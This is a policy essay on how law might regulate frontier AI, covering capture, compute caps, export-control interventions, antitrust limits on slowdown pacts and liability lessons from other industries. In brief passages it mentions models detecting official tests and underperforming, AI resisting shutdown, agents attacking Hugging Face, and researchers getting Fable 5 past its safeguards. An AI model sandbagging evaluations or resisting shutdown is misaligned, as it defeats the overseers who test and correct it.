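A regulator may end up serving the companies it oversees. Ball explains that this can happen without corruption, since officials who know less than the companies naturally defer to them. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) raises the concern that companies use their own safety tests to steer governments towards voluntary standards. When California considered an AI safety bill in 2024, Amodei argued that the science of testing was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. Yew and Judge claim only that companies' tests also serve to steer governments, not that the tests are useless.

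Because companies could capture the regulator, it should have its own technical staff and let outside researchers check its tests. The risk of capture is a poor reason to rely on voluntary frameworks instead, because companies write those entirely by themselves. Ball acknowledges that the British and American AI safety institutes have recruited capable people despite limits on government pay.

He worries at least as much about other interest groups. Doctors, lawyers and teachers might press a powerful AI regulator to protect their jobs, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. A legislature could prevent much of this by giving the regulator authority only over severe harms such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

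Ball's own proposal would let several private bodies compete to certify developers under government supervision. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition might produce better tests than a single agency would, but it might also lead certifiers to attract business by being lenient, which he includes safeguards to prevent. Third parties would lose the right to sue over some of the harms that the market does least to prevent. The proposal would therefore improve safety only if certification made developers take more precautions than the threat of those lawsuits would.

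Fixed compliance costs are a serious problem for small companies. A $20 million audit adds 4 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, but would take two-thirds of the revenue of a start-up that earns $30 million a year. The law could exempt small companies, but Ball warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics soon becomes outdated, because frontier models quickly become ordinary. Some early thresholds also missed the first reasoning models, which became more capable through training that the thresholds didn't account for. He would regulate the company instead of the model. A legislature could, for example, cover only companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year.

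Exemptions also involve a trade-off. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that measures that decentralise AI may make enforcement harder. If exemptions help more companies reach the frontier, they may also intensify the race.

Rules can also become obsolete because agencies lack money and up-to-date technology. Ball's example is the US bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has outdated computer systems and too little funding even though both parties support its work. A statute can reduce the problem by setting a goal and letting the regulator revise the tests, much as developers already revise their own frameworks. But this helps little if Congress doesn't fund the staff to make those revisions.

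Liability can help when a standard becomes outdated, provided that complying with the standard doesn't protect a company from lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that compliance sometimes should give this protection. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage useful innovation, so companies may innovate more under a clear standard that limits their liability. Shavell opposes this protection because courts can feasibly examine far more of a company's conduct than a regulator can. His view suits frontier AI better while the tests remain so incomplete, because a developer protected from lawsuits by passing last year's test would have little reason to look for dangers that the test missed.

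## Could the law slow the race itself?

Safety standards govern how carefully companies develop AI, so a developer can meet every standard in force and still start training a much more capable model the next day. The law could also limit how fast companies develop AI or how large their models become, however careful they are. In the same way, a city can require lorries to have good brakes and also limit how many may enter the centre.

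Rules that require testing overlap with rules that limit pace, because a three-month test can delay a release by three months. But a developer can shorten that delay by hiring more testers, while a limit on pace applies however much the developer spends. The case for limiting pace is that safety research needs time. In Gan's model, a common rule that slows every lab lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent.

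### What a regulator would have to check

The mildest legal measure is to have officials review a finished model before its public release. They have to establish what the model can do and whether the company later sells the same model it submitted. A company could avoid review by releasing a series of updates that each look too minor to count, or by keeping the model for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so a review before release would not have covered it. A developer can also train its next model while officials test the current one. The review may even free computing power for research, since the developer does not yet need those chips to serve customers.

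A licensing law can require permission for training as well as release. The regulator must then find every company doing work that requires a licence, including those that never apply. A developer might design a project to fall just outside the legal definition, or train the model in a country that requires no licence.

A cap limits the computing power a company may use for a training run, or the share it may devote to research. Large data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a model, run experiments or answer customers' questions. An inspector would need records of what the chips were doing and a way to verify them. A developer could record experiments as customer use, split one run between several sites, or shift its effort to a stage of training the cap doesn't cover. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pre-training, so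 a cap on pre-training alone would have missed most of it.

A fixed cap on computing power also loosens over time. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result. After three years, a developer at the cap could build a model that would once have taken eight times as much computing power. To hold capabilities still, the regulator would have to halve the cap every year.

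Stopping the construction of data centres would be easier to police. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in March 2026, would halt construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The measure is blunt because it would restrict harmless AI services along with frontier training, and it would still let developers use the data centres they already have.

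To enforce a ban on a kind of system, someone must decide which systems it covers and be able to examine models that companies never release. A developer could build a system that narrowly avoids the ban but leaves the missing ability easy to add. A model might also detect the official test and perform below its true ability.

Nearly all of this depends on access to the companies. Amodei's September plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside each developer and have access similar to an employee's. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that he compared these evaluators to the supervisors US regulators station in large banks. Anthropic has committed to admitting such evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

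### A voluntary review and two interventions

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directed agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and the administration dropped it after companies complained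 of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service points out that major developers may decline to join a voluntary scheme, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the danger. The test for a covered model also concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

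Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that on June 10 Amodei called for binding tests and for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that failed them. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to order his company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards and more restricted access. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

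Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved US organisations.

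On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Licensing without a licence

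The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's product can hardly treat the next request as optional. A writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, and in *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two interventions as confirmation. The description fits releases fairly well but not training, since no company needed approval to train a model.

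The legal basis for the June 12 order is weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer, not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and said in 2016 that technology is not released just because someone could potentially access it.

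The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger rival. If a foreign company can copy the model's abilities by collecting enough answers, access starts to resemble a transfer of technology. The essay answers that the rules do not control ordinary compiled software in this way, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct its source code. Commerce also cited a provision on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but its order covered nearly all foreigners worldwide. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23.

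Congress could settle the question of authority with a statute, but secrecy is a separate problem. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition ranging from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity asked Trump to release the framework. The coalition warned that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

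Keeping the safety standard secret weakens the incentive to invest in safety. A developer that knows the standard can pay for the work needed to meet it and release sooner. One that doesn't may gain more from investing in good relations with officials. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes a law firm already advising companies to approach agencies early to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could use the same discretion to hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

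The Atlantic Council's article proposes public criteria for restricting a model. The government's AI testing centre would review models, and the Commerce Department could enforce restrictions only on the basis of the centre's written findings. Emergency orders would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The government could still act quickly if a dangerous model required it, and developers would know what they had to do.

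The two interventions probably did little to slow the race. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales, and OpenAI lost about 12 days of general release. Anthropic's research may also have suffered while its foreign staff lacked access. But rivals could keep training and selling their own models, because neither intervention applied to all developers.

### Why rivals hesitate to agree among themselves

If all frontier developers want to slow down, they could in principle agree to do it without a regulator. Amodei's second step asks companies in democratic countries for something close to this. They might agree that a model with a certain dangerous ability must pass specific tests before anyone develops it further. They might also agree to limits on computing power, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

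The obstacle is the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those between competitors that do nothing but restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement on the pace of AI development as a restriction of output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it lawful. Companies would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each still chose its own timetable.

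In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an argument much like the one AI companies would make if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous. The engineers' professional body had barred its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers could not overrule that decision by agreement.

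The law is this severe because an agreement to postpone a frontier training run would save each company a great deal of money while customers waited longer for a better product. The companies might sincerely fear the next model and still benefit from the savings, so a judge would struggle to tell how much of the delay was for safety.

Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the subscribers' claims that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when they publicly endorsed the essay, and that slower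 progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their case looks hard to win on the public facts, since praising an essay is quite different from promising rivals to do what it recommends. But even a weak suit is expensive, and it gives lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing the pace of development at all. The plaintiffs allege harm to customers, while much of the benefit of slowing down would go to people who buy nothing from these companies, and antitrust law gives little weight to that kind of benefit.

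Few antitrust specialists want an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that in November a panel of antitrust experts mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One panelist feared that new technology would make Congress's rules obsolete, and another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

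Guidance would fill a gap. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The Justice Department can also tell companies, in a business review letter, whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe. A 2014 policy statement already reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats. A similar statement could cover dangerous test results or methods of containing agents.

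Such guidance would help developers share safety work, but it would do little for the hardest question, an agreement on pace. The 2014 statement covers technical warnings, not how much companies produce or when they release it, and a business review letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. A limit set by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not conspired with one another. It would also take the choice of pace away from the companies that profit from it.

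### Banning superintelligence, or self-improvement

The most far-reaching proposal in Congress comes from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. As summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

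The ban's weak point is its definition of superintelligence. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. People usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability and call those that only match it AGI. On September 3, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban might cover a product already on sale. A second test, whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely run it to completion.

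A narrower ban would forbid only recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as a main reason to slow down because it has begun to shorten the time between generations of frontier models.

A ban on using AI to improve AI would also be hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training software is using AI to improve AI, and a rule that forbade this would forbid much of what developers do every day. A more workable version might bar AI agents from designing and launching training runs unless a person had approved each one. Inspectors could check the logs for approvals, but a company under pressure might have one employee approve hundreds of runs a day without reviewing them. To prevent this, the law would have to limit the number of runs or the computing power they use, which would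 bring back the problems of a cap.

### Would restraint hand the lead to someone else?

The usual objection to all these measures is that less careful developers will overtake the ones that obey. A common rule answers this objection within one country if the regulator can enforce the rule, but it does not address competition from abroad. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by a risk-intelligence company, warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting American models could give Chinese rivals a victory.

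How much this matters depends on the legal instrument. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. A review that adds 30 days to every release, without interrupting research, would cut their lead in released models to about five months and leave it there. A cap that halves their rate of progress would eliminate the lead after a year if rivals continued at full speed. The most advanced model in the world would then be six months behind where it would have been without the cap. A stricter cap would let rivals catch up sooner, but the delay would still be six months. Restraint by one country can therefore delay the frontier by no more than the length of its lead, unless the others slow down too.

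The actual American lead over China seems to be short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites figures showing that the performance gap between the two countries' models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. He concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules for an advantage that will vanish anyway. But the same figures support the opposite worry, since a country with a small lead has little room to slow down alone. The figures are also old for this industry, and they measure the gap in test scores rather than in months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

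Abiri also argues that good regulation need not slow innovation, partly because research on environmental rules has found small effects on competitiveness. That may well be true of testing and reporting duties, but it doesn't support a cap on the pace of development, which works only if it slows developers down.

The invented case assumes that rivals make progress independently. If they rely heavily on distilling American models, slower progress at the frontier would slow them too. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities in this way, but these warnings do not show how much of their progress comes from copying. The more rivals depend on copying, the weaker the objection and the stronger the case for controlling access to the most capable models.

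Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit national rules in a different way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) emphasises that a developer loses control of a model's parameters once it publishes them. American officials can review an American model before its release, but they cannot recall a Chinese model that has already been published. Holding back an American model to keep hackers from using it therefore works only until an equally capable open model appears. This matters less for limits on training meant to prevent people from losing control of AI, because having a weaker model already available does not make the next, stronger one any safer.

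Foreign developers can also face restraint at home, though the objection tends to assume they don't. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that China's government can already veto the AI products its citizens use. Much of that control concerns the content these products may produce, so it shows that Beijing can restrain its developers but not that it would slow them down for safety.

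Amodei's plan may make it harder to negotiate a limit that binds both countries. In his essay, he expressed a wish to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". From an American point of view, a longer lead makes it safer to slow down, but it gives Beijing a reason to suspect that the talk of safety is a way to stay ahead. The third step of Amodei's plan would bring in countries like China and use inspections to verify compliance. Each side would then have to admit the other's inspectors to its most valuable laboratories, or find a way to measure training runs from outside.

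## What happened when other industries faced liability or mandatory standards?

Other industries have lived with liability and safety rules long enough for economists to study the effects. None closely resembles frontier AI, where companies race to be first and may do severe harm to outsiders:

| Industry | Race to be first? | Harm to third parties? | Can outsiders measure safety? | Can companies pay for the harm? |
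|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical implants | Some | Rarely, since most victims are patients | Partly, from injury reports | Large suppliers can, small makers often can't |
| Oil tankers | No | Yes | Yes, from the oil spilled | Often only with insurance |
| Cars | Some | Yes | Yes, from deaths and injuries | Mostly |
| Nuclear power | No | Yes | Yes for minor faults, hardly for meltdowns | Up to a limit, through a shared pool |
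| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes for some faults, hardly for catastrophes | The largest could pay for a $20 billion accident, but nobody could pay for a global catastrophe |

### Liability and research spending

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared the liability costs of large US manufacturers in the 1980s with their research spending. Higher liability costs went with more research when those costs were low to moderate. They went with less research, as businesses often warn, only when the costs were very high. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

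The study compares different firms, so it can't easily establish whether research spending affects liability costs or the reverse. A company that invents risky new products will have high research spending and high liability costs even if neither causes the other. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that causality is hard to determine. He also reports that industries with rapid technological change have higher liability costs relative to sales, and concludes that courts dislike novelty.

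In one experiment, state judges chose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk might have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on average, 57 percent of the judges chose the old one. They explained that companies attract less blame for familiar dangers. If juries think the same way, an AI developer could pay more for an accident than the maker of an equally dangerous but familiar product.

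Changes in the law provide a better test than comparisons between firms. Many US states have capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduces what a negligent doctor might have to pay. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2017) found that these caps led to fewer medical device patents, especially in fields where patients sue most often. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they put the fall in medical instrument patents at roughly 14 percent. Doctors facing less risk from lawsuits had less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries, so inventors had less reason to develop them.

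A similar effect is plausible in AI. If hospitals and banks had to pay for the mistakes of the models they use, they would want more reliable ones, as Tsoy's travel agencies do.

### Why suppliers abandoned medical implants

Liability can also drive companies out of a market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after Vitek, the leading US maker of artificial jaw joints, failed. Surgeons liked Vitek's implants at first, but later found that they broke into fragments and damaged bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants.

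Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, during a wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers. Many of the others required customers to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had the money to do so.

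Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave a market instead of charging more. Suppose the value customers place on a unit of material, net of their own development costs, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The material costs nothing to make, so the supplier earns most by charging 0.5 and selling to half of them. If each unit brings an expected liability cost of *l*, the best price is (1 + *l*)/2. A liability cost of 0.4 therefore raises the price to 0.7 and cuts the share of potential customers who buy from 50 to 30 percent. Once *l* reaches 1, no customer will pay enough to cover it and the supplier leaves the market. The supplier can still sell the material to carmakers and textile firms, so its own research may not suffer.

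Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to patenting for the other devices. Patenting by US implant makers also fell relative to that of foreign makers, which had better access to suppliers abroad, so patients' loss of confidence in implants is unlikely to explain the decline. Patenting in polymers did not fall significantly, even at DuPont.

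In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability for implants they had no part in designing or making. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later, though Galasso and Luo call their analysis of the recovery only illustrative. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting the value of any injuries avoided because fewer risky implants reached patients.

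Makers of small aircraft had a similar experience. According to Viscusi's *Liability*, victims or their families sued in 90 percent of crashes, even though pilot error caused 85 percent of them. US production had nearly stopped by the 1990s. In 1994, Congress barred most lawsuits over aircraft more than 18 years old, and production later resumed.

Liability encourages safer designs when the company that pays can reduce the danger at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, leaving the market may be the company's best response. DuPont could not have prevented the lawsuits by making a better polymer, and aircraft makers had limited control over careless pilots.

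Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could repeat the history of implants, because start-ups often depend on large suppliers and may go bankrupt when something goes wrong. The comparison fits a chip maker or cloud company better than a frontier developer, which designs its own model and can change how it behaves. But a developer that had to pay for every mistake its customers made might stop serving hospitals or small firms. Like DuPont, it could continue its research and sell to everyone else. The law would then restrict who can use the model without slowing the race to build larger ones. A legislature could reduce this risk by making developers liable for faults in the model and for harm done during training, while letting courts quickly dismiss claims over a customer's own design mistakes.

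### Lawsuits against the companies that made the devices

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied lawsuits against device makers themselves, using data on 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. They focused on mass litigation, in which a single federal judge handles the early stages of many lawsuits over the same product. Sixteen of the firms had faced it.

While a firm was being sued over a category of device, its chance of applying to sell a new device in that category was roughly 22 percent, about 40 percent lower than the 37 percent chance in years without litigation. Other firms selling the same kind of device also introduced fewer new ones, but their decline was about half as large. The sued firms did not slow down in other product categories or patent less.

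The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and the rate of new products returned to its earlier level around the second year after it ended. Part of the delay seems to be strategic. A plaintiff may be able to present a safer design as evidence that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, which can delay the improvements that litigation is supposed to encourage.

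The devices that did appear during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems later reported with them, and firms filed more safety-related patents during the lawsuits. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk to a patient.

A developer that held back improvements for seven years, longer than ChatGPT has been available, would lose its customers, so lawsuits probably won't delay new AI models as much as they delayed new devices. But a developer might still hesitate to add an individual safeguard, such as monitoring, if a plaintiff could use the change as evidence against it. Legislatures could bar courts from treating a later safety improvement as proof of earlier fault. US federal courts and many states already have rules of this kind, with exceptions.

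Changes in regulation also affected how often patients sued. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public could not see, which received 5.8 million reports. Public reports were associated with more litigation, but hidden ones were not. An AI law that requires developers to report incidents confidentially may therefore help a regulator without helping victims. Publishing the reports would strengthen liability, though it could also make companies less willing to report.

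In 2008, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law blocks most state lawsuits over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Lawsuits over these devices then fell relative to those over risky devices that had passed a lighter review. The strictest review relies on clinical evidence that a device is safe and effective. No AI regulator has evidence of that quality about a frontier model, which strengthens Shavell's case against similarly protecting developers that meet a standard.

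### Does liability prevent accidents?

More patents do not necessarily mean fewer injuries. Economists have studied whether liability prevents accidents by looking at tort reform, laws that limit lawsuits or damages. American states adopted these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that changed their rules with states that did not.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that hospitals had more preventable adverse events after states capped damages for pain and suffering. They compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with control states, according to the abstract reproduced by Public Citizen. The finding supports the theory that liability deters carelessness, because the caps left doctors and hospitals with less to lose from it. But Frakes and Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, concluded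 from hospital data from 1979 to 2005 and other health surveys that liability improves care modestly at most.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, reached the opposite conclusion after studying non-road accidental deaths in every US state from 1981 to 2000. They estimated that tort reforms were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper or easier to find. People may also have taken more care when they expected less compensation.

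Rubin and Shepherd's main estimate assumes that, without the reforms, death rates would have changed in parallel across states after adjusting for differences such as income and age. When they instead let each state follow its own long-term trend, the reduction in deaths associated with product liability reform fell from 3.8 percent to roughly zero. That reform had accounted for about 16,800 of the avoided deaths. Caps on pain and suffering damages were still associated with about 2 percent fewer deaths, but the evidence weakened. The 24,000 figure therefore depends heavily on how they treat existing trends, although they call their results robust.

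In *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), the same economists found the reverse for road deaths, estimating that the reforms led to about 7,500 more overall, although some individual reforms reduced them. A commentary in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes the answer to whether tort law deters harmful conduct as "maddeningly inconclusive".

None of these studies comes close to testing strict liability for a frontier developer. The reforms adjusted damages in fields where courts had decided cases for decades, and many of the victims were patients or customers. A developer that has rarely had to pay anyone might respond more strongly to liability. The benefits Rubin and Shepherd propose would also apply more to an AI product that helps doctors than to an experimental agent that attacks a stranger's servers.

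Viscusi's work on punitive damages is closer to the problem of harm to third parties. He compared US states that allow such awards with states that do not, and found no significant difference in toxic chemical accidents, chemical releases or several other risks. This is not strong evidence that punitive damages never deter, because states differ in many other ways and a national company may use the same safety rules in all of them. It does count against relying on rare and unpredictable awards. Weil's proposal would instead tie the award to the estimated risk of a catastrophe, but juries may not follow such a formula.

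Juries can also punish companies for studying a danger. Viscusi told mock jurors that a carmaker had analysed a safety measure using the federal regulator's method and its value for a human life, and they still awarded punitive damages. In a real case, a jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over a minivan door latch after the plaintiff's lawyers attacked the company for comparing a repair's cost with its benefits. An AI developer that writes a candid safety case runs the same risk. If the law required every developer to write one, a jury would have less reason to treat it as a sign of callousness.

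### Oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which combined a mandatory standard with liability and a shared fund. New tankers serving US ports had to have double hulls, and the law phased out older single-hull ships over about 25 years. Shipowners had to prove they could pay for a spill up to a limit. A tax on oil financed the fund, which was for costs the owner did not cover.

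The original liability limit for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton. For a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, that came to about $114 million, while Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. But the limit did not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules caused the spill, which gave owners a further reason to obey the standard.

Large tanker spills became much rarer after 1990, but they had already been declining. ITOPF, an organisation that advises on tanker spills, counts an average of about 25 large spills a year worldwide in the 1970s, nine in the 1980s, eight in the 1990s and about three in the 2000s. The first drop came before the 1990 American law. The later one was due partly to that law and partly to international rules, which began to require double hulls soon after it passed.

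Comparing ships in accidents avoids much of this problem. Yip, Talley and Jin did this for US vessels in a 2011 study and found that double hulls reduced the average spill size by 62 percent for tankers and 20 percent for barges. The study measured the effect of the hulls, but not how many owners would have bought them anyway or whether the threat of liability made crews more careful.

Tankers harm third parties, as frontier AI may, but inspectors can see whether a ship has two hulls, and no comparable structure makes an AI model safe. A 25-year phase-out would also be useless for models that developers replace within months. Two other features of the law would transfer more easily. A legislature could cap liability only for developers that obey the safety rules, and it could apply those rules to foreign companies selling in its market, just as ships from any country had to comply to deliver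 oil to the United States. Controlling market access gives a government less power over AI than over tankers, however, because a foreign developer can train a dangerous model without selling it in that market.

### Seat belts and the long decline in road deaths

The effect of federal car safety standards is also hard to separate from existing trends. Viscusi reports that US road deaths fell from 21.65 per 100 million miles in 1923 to 1.33 in 2008. Congress authorised national standards in 1966, when the rate was about 5.5, and the first ones took effect in 1968. The rate fell by an average of about 3.2 percent a year before Congress acted and about 3.4 percent a year afterwards. Better roads and medical care contributed in both periods, so these rates alone are weak evidence of the standards' effect.

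The effect of seat belts is easier to isolate. Researchers can compare the driver and front passenger in crashes where only one of them wore a belt. Both were in the same car, so long-term improvements in roads and cars can't explain why one was more likely to survive. US regulators use this kind of comparison to estimate that lap and shoulder belts reduce the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45 percent.

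Requiring carmakers to install seat belts did not produce most of this benefit. In the early 1980s, only about one in seven Americans wore them. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984, and is now around 90 percent. An AI law could fail similarly if it required developers to have a monitoring system without specifying when the system must run. In July 2026, OpenAI had monitoring that did not cover its reinforcement learning runs.

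People may also respond to protection by taking more risks. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. Later research on seat belt laws, including a 2003 study by Cohen and Einav, found little sign of this. The idea is still relevant to AI, because labs gain much more from going faster than most drivers do. In Gan's model, racing labs cancel out roughly a quarter to a third of the benefit of audits by speeding up.

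Car companies compete fiercely, and their products can kill people who never bought one. But because the seat belt standard applied to every new car, no company was at a disadvantage for installing them. This supports the case for common rules in AI, particularly for safeguards that developers already know how to build. It offers less support for rules about unsolved problems, because regulators could measure how seat belts performed in crashes before requiring them.

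### Nuclear power's liability cap and its inspectors

Nuclear power comes closest to frontier AI in the size of its worst accidents. Private companies hesitated to build reactors in the 1950s because no insurer would cover a major release of radiation. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited total liability for an accident to $560 million, with private insurers covering the first $60 million and the government promising the rest. The policies also covered suppliers, so they were insured against the kind of claims DuPont later faced as a supplier.

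In 1975, Congress replaced most of the government's promise to cover nuclear accidents with a pool funded by reactor operators. If an accident costs more than the operator's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute. By 2024, each site had to carry $500 million of private insurance, and operators could owe about $160 million more for each of the country's roughly 95 reactors. That made about $16 billion available for a single accident. Victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for further help.

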